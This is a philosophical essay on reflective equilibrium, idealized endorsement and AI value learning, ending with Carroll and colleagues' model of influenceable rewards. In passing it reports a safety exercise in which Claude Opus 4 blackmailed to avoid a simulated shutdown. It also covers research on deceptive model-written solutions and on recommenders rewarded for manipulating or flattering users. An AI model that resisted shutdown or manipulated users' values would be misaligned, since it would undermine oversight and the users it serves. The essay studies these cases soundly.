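In 1979, Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgments people feel sure of are credible. If they aren't, they can be made coherent and still be mistaken. Peter Singer added a reason for suspicion. Most people think it worse to push a man off a bridge than to kill him by diverting a trolley. Singer suggests that we evolved to recoil from the kinds of violence our ancestors could commit, such as pushing, but not from newer ways of killing, such as diverting a trolley. If so, the difference in our reactions is not evidence about right and wrong.

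A small calculation shows how much depends on the starting judgments. Suppose that three of Mara's judgments bear on the same yes-or-no question about what she values, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and all three judgments agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3+(1-p)^3}$$

If three independent judgments on a yes-or-no question agree, and each has probability *p* of being right, the probability that their shared answer is right is 93% for *p* = 0.7, 50% for *p* = 0.5 and 23% for *p* = 0.4. Agreement makes the answer more reliable when the judgments are better than chance, makes no difference when they are guesses, and makes it less reliable when they are biased toward the wrong answer. If all three judgments come from the same video, their errors aren't independent, and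 their agreement may add nothing to the 70% reliability of a single judgment.

Language models are a rare case where researchers can check whether coherence leads to correct answers. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer 100 math problems and then repeatedly replace its answers with ones that fitted better with the others. The model never saw the correct solutions, but its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over forty rounds. Their theory implies that this should work only insofar as the model's earlier training already reflects the right answers, which supports Brandt's point. In some early runs, the model got stuck on answers that were coherent but poor. Tying it partly to its starting point made this less common, and the faithfulness score might protect a person in a similar way. An answer key shows when coherence has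 led to wrong answers in math, but no such key exists for Mara's values.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that the method can incorporate Singer's argument. His evolutionary story is a background theory, and anyone who finds it convincing can give less weight to their reaction to the bridge case. Singer thinks a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts this description but says the method still has some content, because it rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another doesn't count. That may be enough for a philosopher, but a value learner needs more specific instructions, because the method requires Mara to take the research on fish into account but doesn't specify how much it should change her view.

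### The cult member in equilibrium

The cult member who would say 7 under any wording easily meets the standard for narrow equilibrium. His principles explain his judgments, and the cult has given him a theory of human nature that explains his principles. He is calm, he isn't in a hurry, and he wants to get the answer right. In the formal model, faithfulness even counts in favor of what the cult taught him, because he starts with those commitments.

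The wide version can challenge his beliefs. If the doctrine includes claims that outsiders can check, such as a prophecy with a date or a story about the founder, evidence may refute them. He may also have beliefs about what makes a belief reliable. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in *Understanding (2026)*, says that when people make up a coherent story, their beliefs about the world fit together but usually conflict with their beliefs about reliability. The cult member might agree that nobody should trust a conviction that came from a week without sleep. When he remembers his own first week, he has to give up that view, give up his conviction, or explain why he is an exception.

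An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives this idea some support. They had a strong language model write honest solutions to groups of related math problems, and also wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model tended to rate the deceptive solutions as more plausible when judging them one by one. But the honest solutions supported one another more, and a score based on this mutual support separated the two kinds better. However, the strong model was asked to make its false solutions convincing, not necessarily to make them agree with one another, so the result may not extend to cases like a cult's doctrine, which its members have had years to make consistent.

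A thorough cult also teaches its members what to think about reliability, including that tiredness opens the mind, that outsiders are deceived and that doubt is a symptom. A member can then listen to every rival view, explain why each is mistaken and come out more certain. He has considered the arguments, so it's hard to say which step of the method he skipped.

Suppose a second person has exactly the same commitments, principles and background beliefs. She reached them over several years and remembers doing so. He has the same memories, but his are false, because the cult gave them to him along with everything else. Reflective equilibrium is a relation among a person's beliefs, and the two of them have the same beliefs, so if she is in equilibrium, he is too. No test based only on how their beliefs fit together can tell them apart, however wide it is.

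The difference between them is a fact about the past, so exposing the indoctrination requires evidence about the past. Someone could show the cult member that evidence, and his views would then have to fit it too. Wide reflection may lead him to revise them if he accepts the evidence, but he can remain in equilibrium if he has learned to dismiss it as slander. An observer could instead refuse to count his judgments as considered ones. But Rawls's three conditions mostly describe a person at the moment of judging, and the cult member may meet them then. Extending them to cover how he acquired his views would bring back the problems with upbringing and with Christman's criterion.

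Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise a related objection by imagining someone whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium compare such a person to a scientist who can't give up creationism and so reaches bad conclusions by apparently proper methods. Scanlon says we can accept that someone searched conscientiously for equilibrium and still deny that the resulting principles are justified. That seems right, but it relies on our own judgment of the result. An assistant that rejected its user's equilibrium on those grounds would be acting on its designer's values.

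The assistant can do better than that for Mara if it can show her the record of her videos. Without that record, a well-designed campaign could leave her with a 7 that fits everything she believes.

### Proposals for AI systems

Several writers have recently suggested using reflective equilibrium to align language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares the parts of the method to stages of training. The text a model first learns from corresponds to raw moral intuitions, which human ratings of the model's answers then filter into considered judgments. Repeated criticism and retraining resemble the back-and-forth adjustment.

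Brophy also finds important differences between the reflective method and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique in which a model criticizes its own answers using a written list of principles. In the reflective method, a clash with a firm judgment can change a principle, but Brophy found that the principles in Constitutional AI could be held fixed, so that only the answers changed. Brophy also holds that the developers, not the model, do the actual reflecting.

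This is a useful criticism of training methods, but it doesn't provide a test. Brophy calls the comparison a heuristic. His scheme treats the written principles both as moral principles and as background theories, and nothing in the training process settles which they are. In a safety exercise, the model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid a simulated shutdown, which he describes as a case of disequilibrium. But the blackmail already showed that something had gone wrong, and the comparison gives no way to detect disequilibrium in a model that is behaving well. He suggests some mechanisms, such as having a model regularly revisit its value judgments or having models with different moral outlooks debate each other, but says that they "remain preliminary".

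Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, sees language models more as assistants to human reflection, which could compare principles, suggest counterexamples and point out judgments that don't fit together. Mara's assistant could have helped on her Sunday by, for instance, asking why it should matter that fish don't scream. Neuman warns that models may also produce polished reconciliations where people disagree. A smooth paragraph that makes the trout and the principle seem compatible might end Mara's reflection too early.

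Qiu and colleagues' measure of coherence comes closer to a test, because it scores any set of answers by how well a trained model can predict them from one another. In their example, 30% of an imaginary population put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair, even though more people put mustard than mayonnaise on burgers. This is sensible for guessing a missing answer, but it measures whether a person's views commonly go together, which isn't the same as whether they support each other. Someone who refuses caged eggs, avoids most fish and cooks trout for her grandmother would get a low score if few other people do all three, however well she could explain the combination.

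In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, it does matter whether views support each other, but someone must first write down the sentences and the links between them. For Mara, that person would have to decide whether "fish feel pain" counts against "cook the trout". The model also represents the narrow version of the method, unless the modeler builds background theories into the links. Seven sentences allow 2,187 possible positions, including the one that takes no view on anything. Freivogel mentions a real application, a philosopher's defense of a precautionary principle, that easily involves more than a hundred sentences. That would allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ positions, far too many for a computer to search in full.

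## Endorsement: actual and idealized

The cult member's beliefs fit together as well as anyone else's, so a value learner can't rely on fit alone. It could also check whether people approve of changes in their values. *Actual endorsement* is the approval a person gives to one of their values or to a change in it. *Idealized endorsement* is the approval they would give under specified better conditions, such as fuller information and clearer thought.

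Actual endorsement is easier to measure, because the assistant only has to ask. But the answer can mislead whether the assistant asks before, during or after the change.

### Before, during and after

Mara's brother thinks animals don't matter at all. If asked whether he would like to start caring about hens, he would say no and mean it. Then he spends a summer looking after a neighbor's flock. He gets to know the birds, sees how one behaves when she is hurt, and by September he thinks he was wrong. Nobody deceived him, and he could have quit at any time. A value learner that required his approval beforehand would reject this change, because he couldn't have known in advance what he would learn.

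Approval during a change is poor evidence that the change is good when people are punished for saying no. Suppose a manager at a sales firm asks the staff every evening whether they are happy with how their attitudes are developing, and gives the worst shifts to anyone who hesitates. A trainee says yes every evening for three months while he gradually comes to despise customers who don't buy. His answers mostly show that he wants decent shifts. People can also say no halfway through a good change, as Jane might in the middle of a long symphony.

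Elsa, who joined the cult that venerates jazz, is the obvious problem for approval afterwards. She is glad that the drugs worked.

Requiring approval at all three times wouldn't fix this. That test would still reject what the brother learned, and it would accept the change in someone who had always longed to join a cult, enjoyed every session and is delighted with the result.

When a person would judge a change in their values differently before and after it, it isn't clear which judgment should count. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. He thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had enlightened him. He can predict this perfectly and still not know whether to read it. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining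 True to Ourselves*, discusses a similar conflict in late dementia, which may cause people to stop caring about things that used to matter to them. Whoever decides for them has to choose between their former values and their present ones.

### Four ways to idealize

A natural response is to ask what people would endorse if nothing were distorting their answers. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Philosophers mostly developed the theories below to explain what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. We can also use them to test a change of values by asking whether the idealized person would keep the new value.

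In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a desire is rational if it would survive what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they could make a difference, without anyone praising or scolding her. This removes desires that depend on false beliefs or on one unusual experience. If Mara avoided trout because it once made her ill, remembering all the times it didn't might end her aversion.

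But any desire that facts can't change passes Brandt's test. If the cult's conditioning is strong enough, its member's 7 will survive any number of vivid reminders. The test can also remove harmless desires. Mara might lose her appetite for the family trout if she vividly pictured its intestines before every meal, though the intestines are no reason to stop cooking it.

Peter Railton's 1986 theory deals with a different problem, that better information changes what a person needs. In an article on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and the user crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a movie. She has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't bother, because she would already know. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. On his theory, what is good for Mara is what a fully and vividly informed Mara, free of errors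 in reasoning, would want the actual Mara to want in her actual situation.

This removes ignorance and bad reasoning without assuming that Mara should live like an expert. However, it makes the result depend on the adviser's attitude to the person she is advising. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that an adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, out of a perverse wish to see that self suffer. We can't rule this out by requiring the adviser to be benevolent, since that means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permitted but didn't require, and who now wants his actual self to convert too.

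Michael Smith's ideal is stricter. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) restates the view he had defended thirty years earlier, in which a person's fully rational self has no false beliefs or gaps in her knowledge. She vividly imagines what it would be like to get what she wants, and her desires are suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. Smith added that these desires must not be arbitrary, which he took to mean that everyone who reached this state would converge on them.

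The convergence condition removes personal quirks, including any that a cult has implanted, but it adds a demand for generality and unity that not everyone shares. Mara would have to give up her attachment to her grandmother's trout unless it followed from some general desire, such as wanting people to keep up family traditions. There may also be nothing that all fully rational people would want, in which case nothing would be desirable in Smith's sense. Smith now thinks his book gave the wrong answer about what makes our most basic desires open to criticism, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

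The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an ideal that a very powerful AI could act on. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should work out what humanity would want under four conditions:

- **If we knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense he wants box B.
- **If we thought faster.** With another week to think, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want.
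- **If we were more the people we wished we were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan.
- **If we had grown up farther together.** The prediction should include what people would learn from one another, not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

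The AI would act where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but not agree on the best pizza toppings. People's wishes also determine which of their desires the prediction should take into account.

Idealizing endorsement removes false beliefs, hasty thinking, motives that people disown and the effects of isolation. But it also relies on people's ideals for themselves, which somebody may have implanted. The cult member wishes he had fewer doubts, so making him more the person he wishes he were would remove the doubts that might have freed him. Idealization also relies on many years of imagined conversation, some of which could be manipulative.

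### One self and many lives

Railton's adviser has to compare all the lives that Mara could lead. Sobel and Connie Rosati both argued in the 1990s that nobody could do this. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To say which life is best for Mara, the adviser must know what each of them would be like for her.
2. She can know what some lives are like only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another as Mara would.
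4. So no single adviser can know all the lives in the way the comparison requires.

Sobel's example for the third premise is a first kiss. An adviser who has had several kisses no longer knows what another would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. She might avoid this problem by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all her memories at the end. But according to Muehlhauser and crazy88's summary of Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), remembering a life alongside countless others may be very different from living it, and the procedure might drive her mad. She might also have known such wonderful lives that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead.

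Rosati's version concerns character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, someone may have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, she has to be a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would adapt so completely to each that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

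Rosati also doubts that the adviser's verdict would have authority, partly because these theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. That reply helps only if Mara already wants to become kinder to animals.

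The first premise is the easiest to weaken. Norlin suggests requiring the adviser to know only what the person is capable of knowing. Muehlhauser and crazy88 instead replace the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Mara that had developed differently and let them vote and trade. No member would have to live every life, but members could still misjudge the lives they hadn't lived. If most ways of developing drove people insane, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly insane. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think an AI can tolerate some error here because it needs a good estimate of what people value, not a definition.

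That seems right. The argument is a problem for anyone who defines Mara's good by comparing all possible lives, but her assistant is only choosing between trout and lentils. Even Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire theories remained the most plausible accounts of well-being.

### Framing inside the ideal

David Velleman made a different objection to Brandt in 1988. Someone who brings a fact to mind has to represent it in some form, such as words, a picture or a number. Two representations can be equally accurate and still move her differently, and the fact itself doesn't determine which she should use. So Brandt's test may have no single result.

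Take the exhausted trout that spent a minute in the air. Mara could think of the 28% that were still alive twelve hours later, or the 72% that weren't, or she could watch a film of one of them. All three are accurate, and she could dwell on any of them until it was vivid. Giving her all three doesn't solve the problem, because she has to see them in some order. Suppose that the film moves her rating halfway from wherever it is to 10, and the survival figures move it halfway to 4. She starts at 4:

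$$\text{film first: } 4 \to 7 \to 5.5 \qquad\qquad \text{figures first: } 4 \to 4 \to 7$$

In both cases she ends up with exactly the same information. (Someone who weighed evidence perfectly wouldn't show this effect, but the theory would then need an account of how to weigh it, and not just a list of facts.)

Idealization removes some causes of framing effects. A fully informed Mara wouldn't misread the question, and she wouldn't infer anything from its wording because she would already know whatever the wording could reveal. But if she still gave different answers under different framings, the assistant would again have trouble telling an unsettled value from a distorted answer.

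Sobel's account of idealization suggests choosing the representation that gives a person the most accurate impression of what an option would be like for them. For ice cream, or for how trout tastes to Mara, that means tasting it. This works less well for the trout's last minute, which isn't part of her experience of dinner. We could ask her to imagine that minute from the fish's point of view, but we would still have to decide how long she should spend on that and how long on her grandmother's kitchen.

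### Why choose those conditions?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on people's attitudes should idealize those attitudes at all. Sobel quotes his comparison with a watch. We charge the battery so that the watch will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, charging the battery would be pointless, because any reading would be correct.

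Subjectivists hold that something is good for a person because of her attitudes toward it. They therefore can't say that idealization helps her detect a value that was already there. They could say that idealized attitudes give more plausible answers than actual ones, but Enoch thinks this is an ad hoc repair unless something else justifies it. He concludes that most of these theories can't motivate the idealization they rely on, though he exempts those offered openly as revisions of our ordinary concept of value.

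Sobel replies that the idealization does track independent facts, but they are facts about what the options are like, not about value. The designers of a taste test can vary the order of the ice creams and have people cleanse their palates between them without any view about which flavor people ought to prefer. If someone wants a thing only because she has a false picture of it, then in a sense she doesn't want the thing as it really is. Dorsey also argues that subjectivism itself calls for some idealization, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

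Sobel's reply works well for information and experience, which covers most of Brandt's and Railton's conditions, but it gives less support to the other conditions. Mara can have an accurate picture of trout and lentils without her desires being unified or matching everyone else's, and without being more the person she wishes she were. Those conditions need another justification. The obvious one is that they lead to better values, but Enoch says subjectivists can't give that answer.

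A value learner can partly answer Enoch's challenge in a way that a subjectivist can't. If the assistant is trying to find out what Mara already cares about, there is a fact for it to get right, and her answer is more likely to be accurate when she is rested. The challenge still applies when her values are unsettled and the idealization is supposed to settle them.

### When ideals disagree

Carlsmith thinks this is the usual situation. We need to idealize people because they have conflicting desires, habits and intuitions rather than an explicit set of goals we could read. Different procedures could resolve these conflicts differently, and he considers three ways to choose a procedure.

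The facts could determine which idealization to use. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it isn't missing any relevant fact. But Mara could know every fact about fish and still be torn between her grandmother's recipe and concern for the animal that suffocated. Full information would also turn her into something very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This being says the patterns are a little like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became that being, but he doesn't know whether that is a reason to listen to it now.

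The person's actual attitudes could determine the procedure. Mara might say that she trusts her judgment most when she is calm and has talked things over with friends. But people can be as torn about procedures as they are about fish, and they can choose badly. Someone might pick a procedure that locks in his present beliefs and never exposes him to the evidence. It's also unclear why Mara's views about procedures should overrule everything else she cares about. If her favorite procedure required her to give up something she loved, she might reasonably doubt the procedure.

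Her idealized attitudes could choose the procedure instead, but that is circular, since we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. We could look for a procedure that people approve of once they have been through it, but Carlsmith points out that a skilled brainwasher could produce that approval too.

The best reply is that the differences may not matter much. Many procedures might lead to similar values. Even if they don't, their results might overlap a good deal, just as we can agree that some people are bald without agreeing on exactly how little hair that takes. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so for him that would be a mistake. By the same reasoning, the assistant could conclude that Mara doesn't want cruelty for its own sake, but it probably couldn't determine whether her weight is 5 or 7.

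For the cases that remain, Carlsmith proposes that people treat their idealized selves as advisers and decide for themselves which to follow. On this view, choosing can partly create a person's values, and she wouldn't have to follow the advisers even if they all agreed. An assistant can't make that choice on Mara's behalf. If it picks the idealization that gives 7, it has decided a question that she hadn't, and she may never notice. It should show her where the idealizations differ and let her choose.

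### The regress

Every idealized self is the product of a series of influences. Mara reads, imagines things and talks to real or simulated people, and each of these can change her values. Some of the changes might be errors, and others manipulation. A fully informed person has presumably read the novel that turns altruists into egoists, so Mara's idealization could include reading it.

So we need to distinguish noise, manipulation and good reasons inside the idealization as well. Carlsmith considers testing whether an influence would have worked with any content. If a speaker could persuade Mara of anything, his success is no evidence for what he says. But people who grew up in a different town would have become attached to that one instead, and such attachments seem fine. And some influences that work only because of their content may still be a kind of hacking.

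We could instead ask whether an idealized Mara would approve of each influence, but producing that Mara requires a second process, and checking that process requires a third. Carlsmith tries adding limits, such as having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while another ten check every step, but he can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

If we define a legitimate change as one that a legitimately idealized person would endorse, this regress is vicious, because we can't apply the definition without already knowing which changes are legitimate. We could stop the regress with an independent account of good reasons, but then that account would determine which changes are legitimate, and we could apply it to Mara directly. Or we could stop at some process and trust it without a further check.

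Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers have to supply a first version of the process, which can then determine what people would want in its place. He accepts that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up with a good place to live. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about what makes a place good to live in.

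The regress does little harm when the aim is to find errors. Someone who suspects her watch is wrong can compare it with a clock without first proving that the clock is perfect. If the two disagree, she can check a third timepiece. She may still be wrong at the end, but less often than if she had never checked. Mara can check her values in a similar way if each check is simple enough for her to judge.

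### Small steps that people can check

A *partial idealization* corrects one identifiable fault and leaves the rest of the person unchanged. For Mara's 7, the assistant could show her the four findings the campaign left out, tell her how the campaign chose its videos and wait until she has slept well. If she then says 6, the assistant has good reason to prefer the 6 to the 7, and she can understand why, though the assistant still hasn't discovered what a perfect Mara would say.

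Yudkowsky recommends a similar limit for people. He uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain someone's predicted wishes to their present self, and he thinks a person helping a friend should act only on predicted wishes the friend would readily agree with. People predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He doesn't apply this limit to a powerful AI, which he thinks should sometimes refuse a fatal wish even if the person has heard the explanation and still insists.

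Shemmer's condition on advice is slightly looser. Mara needn't understand the justification herself, but someone she could reasonably trust must be able to. A warning that her glass contains petrol instead of gin meets this condition, because someone could test the liquid. Shemmer thinks that recommending vanilla ice cream to someone who has only eaten chocolate fails it if the adviser's only ground is that he liked vanilla. The condition seems too strict for an assistant, which can offer her a spoonful. When a small trial takes little effort and is easy to undo, she can check the advice by trying it.

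Steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a large change. If someone nudges Mara by 0.3 points at a time and gets her agreement each time, ten nudges will take her from 4 to 7. So the assistant should also show her the first and last positions together, along with anything she said in favor of the first. It can vary the order of the steps with different users, or predict how she would have responded to another order. If the order makes a large difference, the end point is poor evidence of her values.

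But her earlier self shouldn't have a veto. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Many would have been horrified, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A rule that allowed only changes they would readily have accepted would have blocked much moral progress. He considers appointing a *Last Judge* to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but the judge might be as shocked as the Americans of 1800 and just as wrong.

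His compromise is to trust distant predictions more when they are warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Mara's assistant could likewise ask her to wait before throwing away her grandmother's recipes if it predicts she will bitterly regret it, but it shouldn't fill her freezer with something only a vastly smarter Mara would want. The assistant also can't treat every delay as safe, since fish go on suffocating while she thinks.

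Partial idealization works for Mara because she agrees that sleep, complete evidence and an honest account of the videos would improve her judgment. The cult member has learned to distrust such corrections, so he would reject them. If someone imposed them on him, he would see that as an attack on his values.

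## Learning from changing preferences: what observed behavior cannot settle

An assistant that imposed corrections on the cult member would be changing his values as well as learning them. Mara's assistant also changes her values slightly whenever it picks her recipes or reading, and it then learns from answers it has influenced. Even if nobody designed it to persuade her, its training could reward it for making her easier to please.

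Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume the designer already knows how a person would judge every action and how every action would change her, which is much more than a real value learner knows. Any problem that remains in the model is therefore not due to a lack of data.

### A goal that can move

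In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program looks for the actions that earn the highest total score under a fixed scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule depend on the person. Their model has five parts:

- *s* is the state of the world.
- *θ* is the person's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
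- *a* is the system's action.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world *s*′ and a new cognitive state *θ*′.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person gives to this step when she is in state *θ*.

A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and the *horizon* *H* is the number of steps the system looks ahead. The best policy according to *θ* is the one with the highest expected total score,

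$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H\,],$$

where *r*<sub>k</sub> is the score that *R*<sub>θ</sub> gives to step *k* when the system follows π.

Here the same *θ* is used to score every step, including steps at which the person is no longer in that state. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state she could reach. If one policy is best according to all of them, the designer can use it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which state's scores count.

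### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. The two possible Bobs score these actions differently:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

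Original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he somehow becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designer lets Bob score each step by the values he has at that step. This seems respectful, since he is the one living through it. The totals are then

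$$\text{convert him: } -100+100(H-1)=100H-200 \qquad\qquad \text{leave him alone: } 10H$$

The first conspiracy video loses 100 points because original Bob hates it, but converted Bob gives 100 points to each one after that. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 20 points and converting him earns 0. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 30. Over thirty, the totals are 2,800 and 300. The system can learn to spread conspiracy theories without being told to, because Bob gives higher scores once he believes them.

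Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two selves and a change that can't be undone. If the new self's long-run average score can exceed the best the old self could get, changing the person is optimal for any long enough horizon.

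Even if the scores are right, we can conclude that converting Bob makes him better off only if a point means the same to both Bobs. Original Bob might say he would have answered −5,000 if he had known the system would look thirty steps ahead. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and there would be no natural place to stop.

Adding up scores across selves can even favor an action that every self opposes. Suppose one self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the other gives 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by five points. Yet over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person for the first nine steps earns 185, because the second self gives higher scores to both actions.

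Shortening the horizon to two steps would protect Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. If it picks each video by predicting the session's total length, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with much the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

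### Scoring by the values he started with

The designer could instead score every step by Bob's initial values. The system then gets no credit for satisfying new values it gives Bob, so it leaves his values alone.

But if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he changes his mind for some other reason, it will try to convert him back. Relearning his values every month may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will say he wants more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In Bob's case it preserves a bad starting point, but it could equally stop Mara from ever moving away from 4.

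Using a person's initial values can also justify changing them into someone who hates the result. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10. A system that uses his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

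### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose scores count. In the third column of the table, Bob starts with his original values unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever he is at each step | Converted if the horizon exceeds two steps | Turning people into selves who give higher scores |
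| Final reward | Whoever he is at the end | Converted, even with a horizon of one step | Allowing any influence that wins over the final self |
| Initial reward | Whoever he was at the start | Kept as he was, believer or not | Lock-in, or a later self who is miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Whoever he would have become without the system | Left alone | Giving up on improvements he wouldn't have made anyway, while still allowing some bad influence |
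| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever he is at each step, using only policies that don't alter how his values would have developed | Left alone | Ruling out helpful influence, often by doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Whoever he is now, looking one step ahead | Left alone now, but shown more if he is already a believer | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Picking the wrong self, or moving him away from the right one |
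| ParetoUD | Every self he could become, each with a veto | Left alone | Permitting nothing but inaction |

Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply can earn a high score by flattering or misleading them. Privileged reward covers proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which use the preferences of an idealized self.

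ParetoUD (the last two letters stand for "unambiguously desirable") is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy only if every self the person could reach expects to do at least as well as under inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \geq\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}})\quad\text{for every reachable } \theta$$

The system must choose a permitted policy to which no permitted alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. This can allow useful influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook he would prefer cooking, and as a teacher he would prefer teaching, but his present self and both possible future selves think staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the objective gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

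With Bob, the objective permits only inaction, because original Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows him a conspiracy video. That is the right result, but the objective can also block good changes. It gives every reachable self a veto, so a self that only brainwashing could produce can stop an assistant from doing something helpful, even if the assistant would never brainwash anyone. Kanwal and Tran expect that in practice ParetoUD would mostly recommend doing nothing.

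It also isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A recommender, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Unanimous approval also does not show that the means are acceptable. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. The system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three and so drink two. ParetoUD recommends this, but Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether it is acceptable.

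### Corruption or education?

Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which will energize her, or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energized, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

If we replace "original" with "tired", "converted" with "energized" and "show conspiracy content" with "nudge", Bob's case is mathematically identical to Diana's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the recommender to show Bob conspiracy content.

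Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a single right way to act in each case, the mathematical structure alone may not reveal it. Suppose a general rule *f* takes the structure *M* of a case and returns an action. Since

$$M_{\text{Bob}} = M_{\text{Diana}}, \qquad\text{it follows that}\qquad f(M_{\text{Bob}}) = f(M_{\text{Diana}})$$

If two cases give a rule the same inputs but call for different actions, the rule gets at least one of them wrong. This applies to all eight objectives, unless the designer uses a privileged reward and picks the favored self separately for each case. It also applies to any more sophisticated rule that uses the same inputs. More observations can help separate error from true change, but they don't help here because the learner already has all the numbers, and they are the same in both cases.

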